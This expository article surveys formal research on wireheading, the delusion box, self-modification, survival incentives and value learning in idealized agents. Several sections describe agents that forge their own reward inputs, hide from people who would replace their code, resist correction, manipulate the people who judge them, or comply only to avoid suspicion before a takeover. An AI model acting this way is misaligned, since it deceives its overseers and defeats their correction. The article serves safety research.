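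The third agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It predicts the observation with the most total weight among the programs that still fit what it has seen. Each time it is wrong, it discards the programs that failed, which held at least half of the remaining weight. It therefore makes about ten errors while learning a world with a starting weight of 1/1,024. But all the worlds that contain a box have more weight together than any one of them has alone. If their combined weight is 1/8, the agent needs only about three errors to conclude that there is a box, well before it has worked out what lies behind it. It can then program the box to output an endless row of zeros and never make another mistake.

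The reward-seeker can program the box to change only the reward and let everything else through, so it receives 1 at every step and still sees the world accurately, as Olds's rats did. The goal-seeker's and prediction-seeker's scores depend on the observations themselves, so these agents have to replace their real observations, which blinds them to the world. Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeker to a drug user that can still reason and learn about its surroundings. They think the two blinded agents are closer to the human case.

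A goal-seeker needs forged observations for only a few steps, because after its single success it can gain nothing more from the box or the world. But a prediction-seeker has to keep the box running, because any real observation of a complicated world might lead to a prediction error.

Tampering is harder to detect in the reward-seeker. It could still answer questions about its surroundings correctly, so testing its knowledge would not reveal the tampering. Seeing its surroundings would also help it protect itself, which matters in the second half of Ring and Orseau's paper, where the environment can rewrite the agents' code.

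The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker tamper with their inputs in the strict sense. The reward-seeker differs slightly, because something in the environment has already calculated the reward and the box only alters the number on its way to the agent. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) keeps only this narrower version. In its example, a chess judge awards 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and a self-delusion function can change the award before it reaches the agent. An agent that has set its reward sensor to report 1 receives the maximum reward even if it loses every game.

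### The agent that wants to learn

The fourth agent seeks knowledge. Its utility is $-\rho(h)$, which increases as the agent rules out more possible worlds. The agent maximizes this utility only at a single time step, $m$ steps ahead.

The box has little to offer the agent, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that eight of the possible worlds contain a box, each with a weight of 0.05, and that the agent lives in one of them. If it feeds itself blank observations, it can eventually rule out every world without a box, because only a box would produce the observations it chose. The remaining weight is then 0.4. It can go no lower, because the eight worlds differ only in the inner environment, which the agent has stopped observing. If the agent observes the inner environment instead, it can tell the eight worlds apart and bring the weight down to 0.05. In the interview *Laurent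 Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2013), Orseau explained the idea more simply, saying that an agent cannot create new knowledge for itself by manipulating its surroundings because it already knows what it would put there.

Ring and Orseau make this argument for an unusual version of the agent that already knows which world it lives in. It uses that knowledge to predict its observations, but its score still counts every world that a learner with the same history could not have ruled out. They argue that this informed agent "will not consistently use the delusion box", which allows for occasional use. They write only that they expect the version that has to learn to behave similarly, yet in their discussion they name it as the only one of the four agents that avoids constant use of the box.

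In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau partly closed this gap by proving that a learning agent of this kind eventually does as well as possible by its own measure, for a class of horizon functions. The proof covers only deterministic worlds, in which the same actions always lead to the same observations. It also covers only long-run behavior, so it doesn't limit how much the agent might use a delusion box early on.

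Ring and Orseau call their claims "statements" and their reasoning "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs, and Hibbard agrees that the arguments look formal but are not complete proofs. This matters little for the reward-seeker, because its inequality is simple algebra and the doubtful step is the assumption that it finds the box. The argument for the knowledge-seeker is weaker because it also depends on what kind of program the box can run.

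### Noise that looks like knowledge

Hibbard (2015) says in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that a knowledge-seeker may prefer the real environment if the box cannot produce observations uniformly at random. A program without randomness can copy, scramble or delete its input, but it cannot add anything the agent couldn't have worked out beforehand. If the box can generate randomness, the agent cannot be sure what it will see.

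The original knowledge-seeker would keep watching such a box instead of exploring the world behind it. It explains the world with deterministic programs, so it treats each toss as evidence about which sequence of heads and tails its world contains, and each toss rules out about half of the remaining probability weight. A box that puts out ten random bits at every step would divide that weight by about 1,000 each time. Looking behind the box to find out which of four equally likely rooms had a light on would divide it only by four.

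The coins don't have to be in the box, because any rich enough source of noise could capture the 2011 agent, the one agent that was supposed to resist the box. Orseau acknowledged in the MIRI interview that this agent might stare at a detuned television for ever, and that one could reasonably call this self-delusion.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, designed a successor to deal with this. The new agent considers worlds that contain chance, so "this is a fair coin" becomes one of its possible explanations. It also earns its score differently. Let $w$ be the probabilities it assigns to the possible worlds. Its uncertainty is the entropy

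$$\mathrm{Ent}(w) = -\sum_{\nu} w_\nu \log_2 w_\nu,$$

where $\nu$ ranges over the worlds, and its score for an observation is the entropy before it minus the entropy after it.

If the agent thinks two worlds are equally likely, the entropy of its beliefs is 1 bit. An observation that shows which world it is in reduces the entropy to 0 and earns a reward of 1. Tossing a coin that is fair in both worlds doesn't change the probabilities, so it earns nothing. An agent rewarded for how improbable each observation was, at $-\log_2$ of its probability, would earn 1 for every toss, no matter how many it had already seen.

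Orseau and colleagues also show that the new agent avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps. The prediction-seeker could stay in a place where every observation is the same and never be wrong, but the new agent would learn nothing there.

Aslanides and colleagues tested both kinds of knowledge-seeker on a grid of 100 tiles, in experiments that *AIXIjs* describes at greater length. Some tiles were walls, and one held a dispenser that gave a reward three-quarters of the time when the agent stood on it. When a tile next to the starting point gave off random observations, two agents that sought improbable observations stayed to watch it, while the new agent explored normally. Without the noisy tile, the results depended on how the agents modelled the grid. When they modelled each tile separately, the new agent had visited 99 per cent of the reachable tiles after 200 steps, against 87 and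 73 per cent for the other two. When they knew everything except the dispenser's position, the averages were 77, 66 and 66 per cent, and individual runs varied widely. In that version the two older agents found the dispenser and stayed, because its irregular rewards were the only noise left. They collected more reward than an agent designed to maximize reward. *AIXIjs* leaves this result unexplained and suggests a software bug as a possible cause.

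These experiments support the claim that the new agent resists noise, but none of the agents in them could write its own observations. In theory, the new agent also resists a coin-tossing box, because it learns nothing from tosses whose odds it knows. This guarantee may be weaker for a real machine. The theoretical agent has unlimited computing power, so it knows what any ordinary program will output. A machine with limited power might be surprised by the result of a long calculation it had set up itself, and a designer who rewarded surprise would then be rewarding it for running pointless calculations.

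Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeker may be the most suitable design for a generally intelligent machine. But such an agent would be poorly suited to carrying out people's tasks. In one of the runs that Aslanides and colleagues illustrate, a knowledge-seeker found the reward dispenser early on and kept exploring, because it had little to learn from more rewards. Hibbard objects that a knowledge-seeker's aims are very specialized, and that it could still do harm in pursuing them, like a chess machine that dismantles people's infrastructure to enlarge its own circuits. He wanted agents that would pursue aims chosen by people and still leave the delusion box alone, and proposed scoring what an agent believes about the world instead of the signals it receives.

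## Giving up sight, memory or the power to act

An agent that uses a delusion box loses at most its view of the world, and it can reprogram the box at any time. Other self-imposed limits are harder to undo. In some formal models, an agent does best by rewriting its own program, even if it can never again choose what to do.

### The simpleton gambit

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring described the most extreme of these bargains, the simpleton gambit, in *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (2011), a companion to their paper on the delusion box. An agent is offered an extremely high reward if it turns itself into a program that always takes the same action. The Alignment Forum's *Simpleton Gambit* explains that an agent that maximizes utility accepts because no other choice would bring as much reward. If the agent is wrong about the offer, it ends up with very little and can do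 nothing about it.

Suppose an agent now earns 0.6 per step. As a simpleton, it would earn 1 per step if the offer is real and 0 if it is not. If the agent thinks the offer is real with probability $p$, it expects $p$ per step from accepting and 0.6 from refusing, so it accepts if $p$ is above 0.6. Discounting doesn't change this, because it scales both values by the same factor.

The threshold is this high because the agent gets only one try. If it instead put a photograph over its camera lens, it could take the photograph off after a single step if the trick failed. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 per step for ever is worth 10 and a reward of 0.6 per step is worth 6. An agent whose one-step trial fails loses 0.6 and is left with 5.4, so the trial is worth $10p + 5.4(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance that the trick works. This is more than 6 once $p$ passes about 13 per cent. A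 reward-seeker that would readily test a delusion box might still turn down the gambit if it had a 50 per cent chance of working.

The same reasoning covers agents that want something other than reward, as long as the offer gives them what they want. A goal-seeker should accept if the simpleton's one action will achieve the goal, and a prediction-seeker should accept if every later observation will be the same. A knowledge-seeker is harder to tempt because a simpleton can't run experiments, so the offer would have to include more new information than the agent could have found by itself.

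An agent that accepts the gambit limits itself, but it need not tamper with its reward. The reward function stays the same, its input is accurate, and whoever controls the reward has used it to get the agent to stop choosing.

### Staying intact to keep the reward

In the gambit, the agent is rewarded for becoming a simpleton. In the second half of their delusion-box paper, Ring and Orseau considered the opposite case, where the agent would lose its reward by becoming one. They placed the agent's code inside the environment, where other things could rewrite it, and let the agent keep its delusion box. They then compared this reward-seeking agent with a "survival agent", which scores 1 at each step if its code is still the original and 0 otherwise.

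They found that the reward-seeking agent and the survival agent behave identically under special conditions. The agent's code can only ever be the original or a simpleton that takes one fixed action and sets the box to report zeros. The box must also let the agent see its surroundings and the true reward. The original code sets the box to report a reward of 1 while it runs, and the reward becomes 0 if the simpleton replaces it. The agent therefore receives 1 on exactly the steps when its code is intact, which is also how the survival agent is scored.

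This changes the agent's incentives. Suppose the cleaning robot has its photograph in place and earns a reward of 1 per step whether or not it cleans. At each step, the chance that somebody will notice and replace its code is 1 per cent if it moves about the office and 0.1 per cent if it sits in a cupboard. It can expect about 100 steps of full reward in the office and about 1,000 in the cupboard, so it stops cleaning and hides in the cupboard.

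A survival agent benefits from exploring, because it can avoid dangers better if it understands them. But Ring and Orseau argue that in some environments it will stop exploring, like the agent that never left its corner because it expected traps. In their example, the environment deletes the agent's code for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action, and the agent eventually gives up that action for good.

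However, an agent can stay intact and still act on the world. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeker might make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and a reward-seeker could do the same. The prediction-seeker has a harder choice, because it needs to watch the world to avoid danger but uses the box to block its view of the world. The knowledge-seeker also wants to keep its code, since it must be intelligent to learn, but it gains nothing from staying intact unless it learns something new.

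The equivalence depends on the assumption that the replacement program earns nothing. If the replacement also kept the box at 1, the agent would lose its code but none of its reward, so it would have no reason to resist the swap. Ring and Orseau's argument also covers only an agent that already knows its world. They think it reasonable to assume that a learning agent would come to behave the same way, but they do not prove it.

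*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) applies similar reasoning to future AI systems. If an AI expects to be able to tamper with its reward later, it has a strong reason to preserve itself now. It might do its assigned work only to avoid suspicion, because it could get much more reward after a takeover. The argument applies only to an agent that plans for reward over a long period, not to one that merely repeats what training has reinforced.

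### Memories that may be false

An agent's memory can be altered even if its code is not. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring let the environment rewrite an agent's record of its actions and observations, and asked whether an agent with unlimited computing power could detect the change.

An agent can sometimes detect a false record by working out what it would have done at each step, given the recorded observations, and comparing this with the recorded actions. If any action differs, the record is false. But a false record can still pass this test. For example, the environment could let the agent act normally for ten steps, then delete the last five and change the final observation that remains. Every action left in the record is one the agent would have taken. The environment can repeat this indefinitely, and each time the agent continues from a record that is partly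 missing and partly wrong.

A reliable clock would expose this trick, because the record would contain too few steps for the time that had passed. To deceive an agent with such a clock, the environment has to invent a full-length history by predicting what the agent would have done. Orseau and Ring argue that it can do this repeatedly to a prediction-seeker or a reward-seeker, because both agents eventually become predictable in some environments. It can deceive a knowledge-seeker only a finite number of times, because no environment can keep predicting that agent's actions. They acknowledge a gap in this argument, since an environment might be able to turn a genuine record into a false but consistent one without predicting anything.

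Unreliable memory can also make it useful to act at random. In one of their environments, the agent's memory returns to the same state after every step, and the agent earns a reward of 1 only if its action differs from the one it took on its second step. An agent that always responds to the same memory in the same way earns nothing. With two actions available, an agent that chooses by tossing a coin earns 0.5 per step on average.

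In these models the environment falsifies the agent's memory, and the agent can affect that memory only through the environment. An agent that used this route to falsify its own record would have an advantage over an outside forger because it knows its own program. It could invent observations and then fill in exactly the actions it would have taken. The record would pass the consistency test, even if the designers ran the test.

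Whether a false memory increases the robot's reward depends on the input to its reward function. If the cleaning robot earns reward for what its camera shows now, a false memory does not directly increase its reward and may lead it to clean the wrong rooms. If it earns reward for the number of clean-ups in its log, it can increase its reward with almost no effort by adding false entries, which is input tampering. The robot might later skip dirty rooms that the log lists as clean, but this would not lower its reward, which depends only on the log.

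### Three ways to value a future self

An agent that can rewrite itself needs a way to decide whether a change is worth making. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that an intelligent system would protect its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future self still pursues them. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows when this holds.

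One example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. It earns a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on playing legal moves and winning. The interface has a bug that lets the agent type a command replacing its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it does so depends on which utility function it uses to judge the future and whether it expects its future self to act differently.

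A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have then. An ignorant agent uses its current function, but assumes that it will go on acting as it does now whatever it changes. A realistic agent uses its current function and also takes into account how the change will affect its actions. For a history $h$, an action $a$ and the observation $e$ that follows, the realistic agent gives the action a value of

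$$Q(ha) = \mathbb{E}\left[u_{\text{now}}(hae) + \gamma V^{\pi_{\text{next}}}(hae)\right],$$

where $\pi_{\text{next}}$ is the rule for choosing actions that it will follow after the change, and $V$ continues to score the future with $u_{\text{now}}$.

Suppose, for example, that careful play earns an average of 0.5 per move, careless play earns 0.1, and the discount factor is 0.9. An agent whose utility is always 1 has no reason to play carefully, so assume it plays carelessly.

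| Agent | Function used to judge the future | Play it expects after the change | Value of keeping the function | Value of replacing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | New | Makes no difference | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Current | Careful | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | Current | Careless | 5 | 1.4 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its function, and Everitt and colleagues prove that always doing so is optimal by its own measure. They warn that in the worst case it would then care only about surviving to enjoy its reward. The ignorant agent is indifferent to such changes, so it might replace its function or damage its own circuits by accident. The realistic agent leaves its function alone.

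Their main theorem is that if a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, every later version of it will also choose optimally according to the original utility function. The proof shows that, at each step, switching to a program that would do worse after some possible observation is worth less than keeping the current one, so the agent would not switch. It may still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code, and the designers don't have to penalize self-modification in the utility function.

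This protects the utility function from the agent, but not the function's inputs. Everitt and colleagues say in a footnote that their result does not stop the agent from altering the chess program to report wins that never happened. If the original utility is the latest reward, a realistic agent will still use a delusion box.

The theorem also assumes that what the agent observes does not depend on how it has modified itself. The simpleton gambit breaks this assumption, because the environment offers the agent reward for changing its code. A realistic reward-seeker that believed the offer would accept it. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) raises a less far-fetched possibility. If others can partly observe an agent's utility function, the agent might change it to make its promises or threats more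 believable, or to resist blackmail.

Even where the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only to agents that choose perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents whose choices may fall short of the best available value by a small amount $\varepsilon$. After $t$ steps of possible self-modification, the expected loss in future value can be as large as

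$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the limit is about 0.03 at step 10 and 1 at step 45, and by step 67 it reaches 10, the most the agent could earn. The limit grows because the agent discounts later rewards. At the start, a loss of 10 at step 67 counts for only about 0.01, so an agent that tolerates errors of that size might adopt a program that works well until then and fails afterwards. These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that a typical agent would deteriorate this far. They also show that an agent does not get worse over time if its knowledge is slightly wrong but it chooses perfectly given that knowledge.

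Designers might not want a perfect realistic agent either. If they specified its utility function badly, the agent would resist their attempts to correct it. It might also remove its own tendency to explore, since exploring usually lowers its expected utility.

### What it is worth to stop existing

An agent that ends its own existence gives up all power to act. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) defines death as the point after which an agent receives no observations and takes no actions. AIXI's model of the world can represent death because the probabilities it gives to all possible next observations may add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.95, Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.05 as a 5 per cent chance of death.

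AIXI adds up reward only over futures in which it receives observations, so death is worth 0 to it even though nobody set that value. Subtracting a constant from every reward can therefore change whether it prefers to survive. Suppose the cleaning robot expects a reward of 0.9 at every step and has a discount factor of 0.9. Carrying on is then worth 9, so the robot prefers to survive. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward, carrying on is worth −1 and death is still worth 0, so the robot prefers death.

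In an ordinary model, the agent always receives another reward, so subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best. If the agent can die and stop receiving rewards, the same subtraction can make it seek death instead of avoiding it. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its world avoids certain death if rewards are never negative and seeks it if they are always negative. Designers can prevent this reversal by modelling death explicitly and shifting its reward by the same amount as the others.

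The reward scale also affects what an agent gains from a delusion box. With rewards between 0 and 1, the box gives the agent a long stream of ones to protect, which is why Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker guards its code. With rewards between −1 and 0, the box can give at most 0, and a future full of zeros is worth the same as death. Such an agent might still tamper, but afterwards it would have no reason to resist being switched off.

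Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safeguard. An agent that preferred to end its own existence would do so once it became capable enough, instead of improving itself further. Unlike a rule that forbids certain behaviour, this would not require the designers to define in advance what counts as dangerous. However, the agent would be of little use, because it would end its existence as soon as it found a way to. Martin and colleagues also acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be a risk, and that designing a relatively safe way for it to self-destruct would be a significant challenge.

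An agent that has to learn about its world may underestimate its risk of dying. Suppose it gives equal weight to a safe world and one with a 10 per cent chance of death at every step. If it survives ten steps, its belief in the dangerous world falls to 26 per cent, and after fifty it is about half a per cent, even if that is the world it lives in. The agent can never observe its own death, which is the only event that would prove the world dangerous. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying goes to zero along the path it actually takes. It may still believe that jumping off a cliff would kill it, because it has never jumped.

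All of this depends on interpreting the missing probability as death. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) argue that it is equally natural to interpret it as total ignorance about what comes next. They extend AIXI to a wider class of utility functions that includes the usual way of calculating value as a special case. The reversal therefore results from AIXI's usual way of valuing the missing futures, which is not the only one possible.

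### The dark room

An agent that wants to avoid surprise can go somewhere with nothing to see, which is easier than dying. The neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed that living things act to keep their observations unsurprising, given their own model of the world. Critics asked why animals don't then find a dark room and stay there. Friston, Chris Thornton and Andy Clark discussed the objection in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012), written as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher.

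They reply that surprise depends on what a creature expects. An animal's body and brain embody expectations of food, warmth and movement, so a dark room that lacks these things would be very surprising. The surprise of an observation is $-\log_2$ of its probability. If an animal expects to eat on 90 per cent of days, a day with food has a surprise of 0.15 bits and a day without food 3.3 bits. Ten days in the dark room add up to about 33 bits, compared with about 5 for ten days outside with food on nine of them.

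This works only if the animal doesn't learn from the room. If it came to expect food on 10 per cent of days, ten days without any would add up to only 1.5 bits of surprise, and it could stay. Its expectation of food must therefore stay the same despite the evidence, like the low forecast that the cleaning robot had to stop from updating. In *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone made the related criticism that a theory explains very little if it can explain any behaviour by adding a suitable expectation. An expectation of food that persists however long the animal goes hungry also looks much like a desire for food. Defenders answer that animals try to reduce the surprise they expect in future, which gives them a reason to explore and resolve uncertainty now.

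An artificial agent with fixed expectations might just swap the dark room for a delusion box. If it expects to observe meals, forged observations of meals will satisfy it. An animal is harder to satisfy this way because it also observes its own hunger, which a picture of food doesn't relieve.

### Whisky and gold

*AI Safety Gridworlds*, a 2017 paper by Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind, includes a small test of self-modification for learning agents. The agent moves through a grid, losing 1 point per step and earning 50 for reaching the gold. One square along the way contains whisky, which gives the agent 5 points but makes it act randomly 90 per cent of the time from then on.

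Suppose the direct route through the whisky would take a sober agent five steps and the way around it takes seven. An agent that goes around earns 43. An agent that drinks the whisky still has three squares to cover, and in a long corridor it advances only a tenth of a square per step on average. It therefore needs about 30 more steps and earns about 23 in total. An agent that ignored the effects of drinking would expect 50 from the direct route.

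Leike and colleagues tried two versions of Rainbow, then one of the stronger programs for learning video games. One version used Q-learning, which values each situation as though the agent will take the best action from there on, and it learned to drink the whisky. The other used Sarsa, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes, including its random ones, and it learned to go around the whisky.

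The Q-learning version made the same mistake as an ignorant agent, because it judged the drink by what a sober agent would do afterwards. Sarsa corrected this without an explicit model of self-modification, but only because the agent sobered up at the start of every attempt and could learn from having been drunk. An agent that accepted the simpleton gambit could not learn this way, because it would not get another attempt.

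## Scoring the world instead of the signal

Putting the photograph over the cleaning robot's lens increases its reward because the reward depends on the camera's reading, not on what the robot knows about the floor. Designers could instead give the robot a utility function over world states, which scores what the robot believes the world is like and uses its signals only as evidence. They would then have to write that function or find a way for the robot to learn it.

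### Learning what to value

In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed a design for agents that start out unsure of their own utility function. The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* explains how it works. The agent has a set of candidate functions and a rule for how likely each one is, given its history of actions and observations. It picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_h P(h\mid a)\sum_U P(U\mid h)\,U(h),$$

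where $h$ ranges over the histories that might follow and $U$ over the candidates. It therefore judges each possible future by the functions it would find likely by then.

The post's example is a drone that delivers a sandwich without knowing whether the customer is at home or at work. Suppose a correct delivery scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and looking up the address subtracts 0.1. If the drone judged the outcome by its present beliefs, which give each place a 50% chance, going to either place would score 0.5 and looking first would score 0.4. If it instead uses the beliefs it will have after looking, looking first scores 0.9, so it looks up the address before delivering.

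Judging by future beliefs also gives the agent a reason to influence them. The post proposes a test for this, using a hypothetical program that flags handwritten nines and learns what counts as a nine from people's corrections. Suppose the program had a magic button that rewrote people's brains. If pressing it would raise the program's expected utility, the design is unsafe, even if no such button exists. Dewey's formula alone doesn't determine whether a design passes this test. Its inner sum is a function of the history, so the agent behaves as if it had one fixed and complicated utility function. Whether the agent would gain by pressing the button depends on the rule $P(U\mid h)$ that the designers wrote.

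### Utility computed from a model

Hibbard proposed that an agent first learn a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then calculate utility from the state of that model. By taking its actions into account, the agent can identify which observations it produced itself. A robot that has just taped a photograph of a clean floor in front of its camera can predict that it will see a clean floor whether or not the real floor is clean, so the image is no evidence about the real floor.

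In the cleaning example, when the reward was the camera reading, using the photograph earned 6.0 over six steps and cleaning earned 5.4. A robot that scored its own estimate of how clean the floor was would expect dirt to build up behind the photograph, with the clean share of the floor falling to 0.3, then 0.1, then zero. Using the photograph would then earn a total of 0.4, so the robot would clean.

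In the simpler of Hibbard's two small examples, the agent earns 1 whenever it correctly predicts the next value of a switch, which takes a new random value every fourth step. The agent can overwrite its observation of the switch. While learning, it discovers that the old value returns when it stops overwriting, so something other than its observation must be storing that value. If it keeps watching the switch, it predicts correctly on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, for an average reward of 0.875, compared with 0.5 if it overwrites its observation.

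These agents lose by blinding themselves because they need new information. Hibbard notes that in a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would no longer need to observe it, so the agent would neither gain nor lose by using a delusion box. He also acknowledges that two examples do not prove that a whole class of agents will avoid self-deception.

The argument depends on the model distinguishing the floor from the camera's reading. Before anyone tampers with the camera, a model that doesn't distinguish them may predict every observation just as well. A robot with that model would conclude that the photograph had cleaned the floor. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, replies that inaccurate models cause simpler and more serious failures, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. But ordinary testing could expose that kind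 of error, whereas the robot's error might not show until the robot found the photograph.

The designers also have to describe what they want before they know what the agent's model will look like. Hibbard's example is a function that returns 1 when John Smith is healthy. The agent must find matches for "John Smith" and "healthy" in its model, and it may find neither. Soares's *The Value Learning Problem* makes the more general point that a machine will act as programmed, even if the program fits its designers' intentions poorly. A sensor is part of the world too, so a function over world states could turn out to score the sensor.

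### Value reinforcement learning

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter try to avoid writing a utility function by hand. They note that an agent with a utility function over world states would refuse Nozick's experience machine, while a reward-seeker would enter it. But rewards are much easier to provide than a utility function. A chess judge, for example, can reward a win without explaining what makes a position good. Their agent therefore uses reward as evidence about the judge's utility function.

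The agent takes one action $a$, which leads to a state $s$. The judge, with true utility function $u^*$, gives an inner reward $\check r = u^*(s)$, which the agent never sees. The agent instead receives the observed reward $r = d_s(\check r)$, where the self-delusion function $d_s$ describes what the sensor does to the reward in that state. An accurate sensor leaves the reward unchanged.

The agent has two sets of beliefs. $B$ covers what will happen: $B(s\mid a)$ is the probability that an action leads to a state, and $B(r\mid s)$ is the probability of then receiving reward $r$. $C$ covers what is valuable: $C(u)$ is the probability that $u$ is the judge's utility function. Adding up $C(u)$ over all the functions that give state $s$ a score of $r$ produces $C(r\mid s)$, the probability that the state deserves that reward. The value of an action is

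$$V(a)=\sum_s B(s\mid a)\sum_r B(r\mid s)\sum_u u(s)\,C(u\mid s,r).$$

Without a further constraint, this agent is no better than an ordinary reward-seeker. After receiving $r$ in state $s$, it rules out every utility function that would have given that state a different score. All the remaining functions satisfy $u(s)=r$, so their average is also $r$, and the formula becomes

$$V(a)=\sum_{s,r}B(s\mid a)\,B(r\mid s)\,r,$$

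which is the expected observed reward.

A chess example shows how this can go wrong. The agent thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the judge wants it to win, in which case losing scores −1, and a one-third chance that the judge wants it to lose, in which case losing scores 1. A neutral position scores 0 either way. The unconstrained agent loses on purpose and fixes its sensor at 1. Since only a judge who wanted a loss would reward losing with 1, the agent concludes that it has done what the judge wanted, so tampering with its input has given it an easier goal.

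To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter allow an action only if, in every state it might lead to and for every reward,

$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s).$$

The agent's probabilities for the reward it will receive must match its probabilities for the reward the state deserves. Take a chess agent that has no idea which positions are wins and gives equal probability to rewards of −1, 0 and 1. If it sets its reward sensor to always read 1, it is certain to receive 1, so $B(1\mid s)=1$. But it gives only a one-third chance that the position deserves 1, so $C(1\mid s)=1/3$. The condition rules out this tampering because the mismatch appears in the agent's own predictions, so the designers do not need to list every way to tamper with the sensor.

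The proof that this removes the attraction takes one line. By Bayes' rule, $C(u\mid s,r)=C(u)\,C(r\mid s,u)/C(r\mid s)$, and under the condition $B(r\mid s)$ cancels the denominator:

$$\sum_r B(r\mid s)\,C(u\mid s,r)=C(u)\sum_r C(r\mid s,u)=C(u).$$

The last sum is 1 because each utility function gives a state exactly one score. The value of an allowed action is therefore

$$V(a)=\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s).$$

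The observed reward no longer appears in the agent's objective. In the example with the uncertain judge, losing is now worth $-2/3+1/3=-1/3$ and the neutral position is worth 0, so the agent no longer loses on purpose. It can still learn from whatever reward it receives, but it cannot choose in advance what it will learn from that reward.

Some tampering passes the test. For example, if wins and losses are equally likely, a sensor that swaps them leaves every probability unchanged. An agent with this sensor would learn the opposite of what the judge wanted, but it gains nothing by installing one. Everitt and Hutter assume agents will not tamper without an incentive, since tampering usually takes effort.

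### Where the beliefs come from

Everitt and Hutter tested the idea in a toy model with 20 states. Each state combined one of five situations with a sensor that was accurate, reversed, stuck at −3 or stuck at 3. Rewards ran from −3 to 3, and there were ten candidate utility functions. An ordinary reward-seeker always chose a state where the sensor was stuck at 3. The condition usually left the constrained agent only the states with accurate sensors. Both agents acted once and knew exactly how each sensor worked, so the experiment confirms the algebra but is weak evidence of how the design would perform in a world the agent knew less about.

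The harder problem is making $B$ and $C$ agree whenever nobody has tampered with the sensor. If they disagree in those cases, the condition will exclude actions that don't involve tampering too. Everitt and Hutter suggest starting with a few states in which the designers are sure that nobody has tampered. The agent's reward predictions in those states give a set of linear equations for the unknown probabilities $C(u)$. Two well-chosen states were enough in the toy model, but a realistic set of utility functions would be far larger, and perhaps no choice of $C$ would match the predictions exactly.

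The other approach is to start with $C$ and derive $B$, but then the designers must specify how the sensor distorts the reward in each state. Designers who could do that could instead tell the agent to maximize the undistorted reward.

Everitt and Hutter leave open how well the method works when $B$ and $C$ agree only approximately. Even a small tolerance would allow some tampering. If it were 0.05, the chess agent could have its sensor report 5 losses in every 100 games as wins. This would raise its expected reward from 0 to 0.1, so it would again have a reason to tamper. The method also depends on which utility functions are candidates. One possible candidate is "whatever the sensor reports", and no reward can be evidence against it, whether or not the sensor is accurate. Everitt and Hutter hope that such functions would have too little prior probability to matter.

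### When the agent can change the judge

In this model, the judge's utility function stays fixed and only the sensor can go wrong. But if people supply the rewards, an agent might find it easier to change the people. *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) describes an agent that uses its model of the world to simulate how people would rate different histories. The designers have to decide whose values to use.

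If the agent always uses people's latest values, it can keep up as they change their minds, but it can also gain by making them easier to please. If it judges everything by their values at one fixed date, it has no reason to manipulate them. The designers could program it to move that date forward from time to time, but each move would change its aims, so it might remove the code that moves the date.

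Hibbard's solution uses people's values from just before each action and compares them with their values afterwards. Suppose people would rate the events that follow an action at 0.6 by their earlier values, but at 0.9 by their later ones. The action has made them easier to please, so it gets a value of 0, the lowest possible. The strictest version of the rule allows no such increase at any later time, while two looser versions consider the average or the trend.

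The rule does not distinguish manipulation from help. Successful treatment for depression would also lead people to rate the same events more highly, so the agent would have no reason to provide it. Another, practical difficulty is that the rule assigns zeros to past actions, and the agent must generalize from these to actions it has never tried. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that the agent will always generalize correctly, and suggests estimating the probability instead.

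### Agents that avoid evidence

An agent that wants an easier goal might avoid evidence instead of forging it. Everitt and Hutter's proof rests on the principle that an agent should not expect an action to shift its beliefs about what is valuable, which covers some of these cases. They compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look should not change a person's mind about whether there is any, although seeing the milk should.

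The principle rules out a sensor stuck at 0 if the agent treats 0 as a real reward, because the agent would expect to conclude that every game was a draw. But the principle allows the agent to unplug the sensor and treat the silence as no evidence, because its beliefs would then stay the same.

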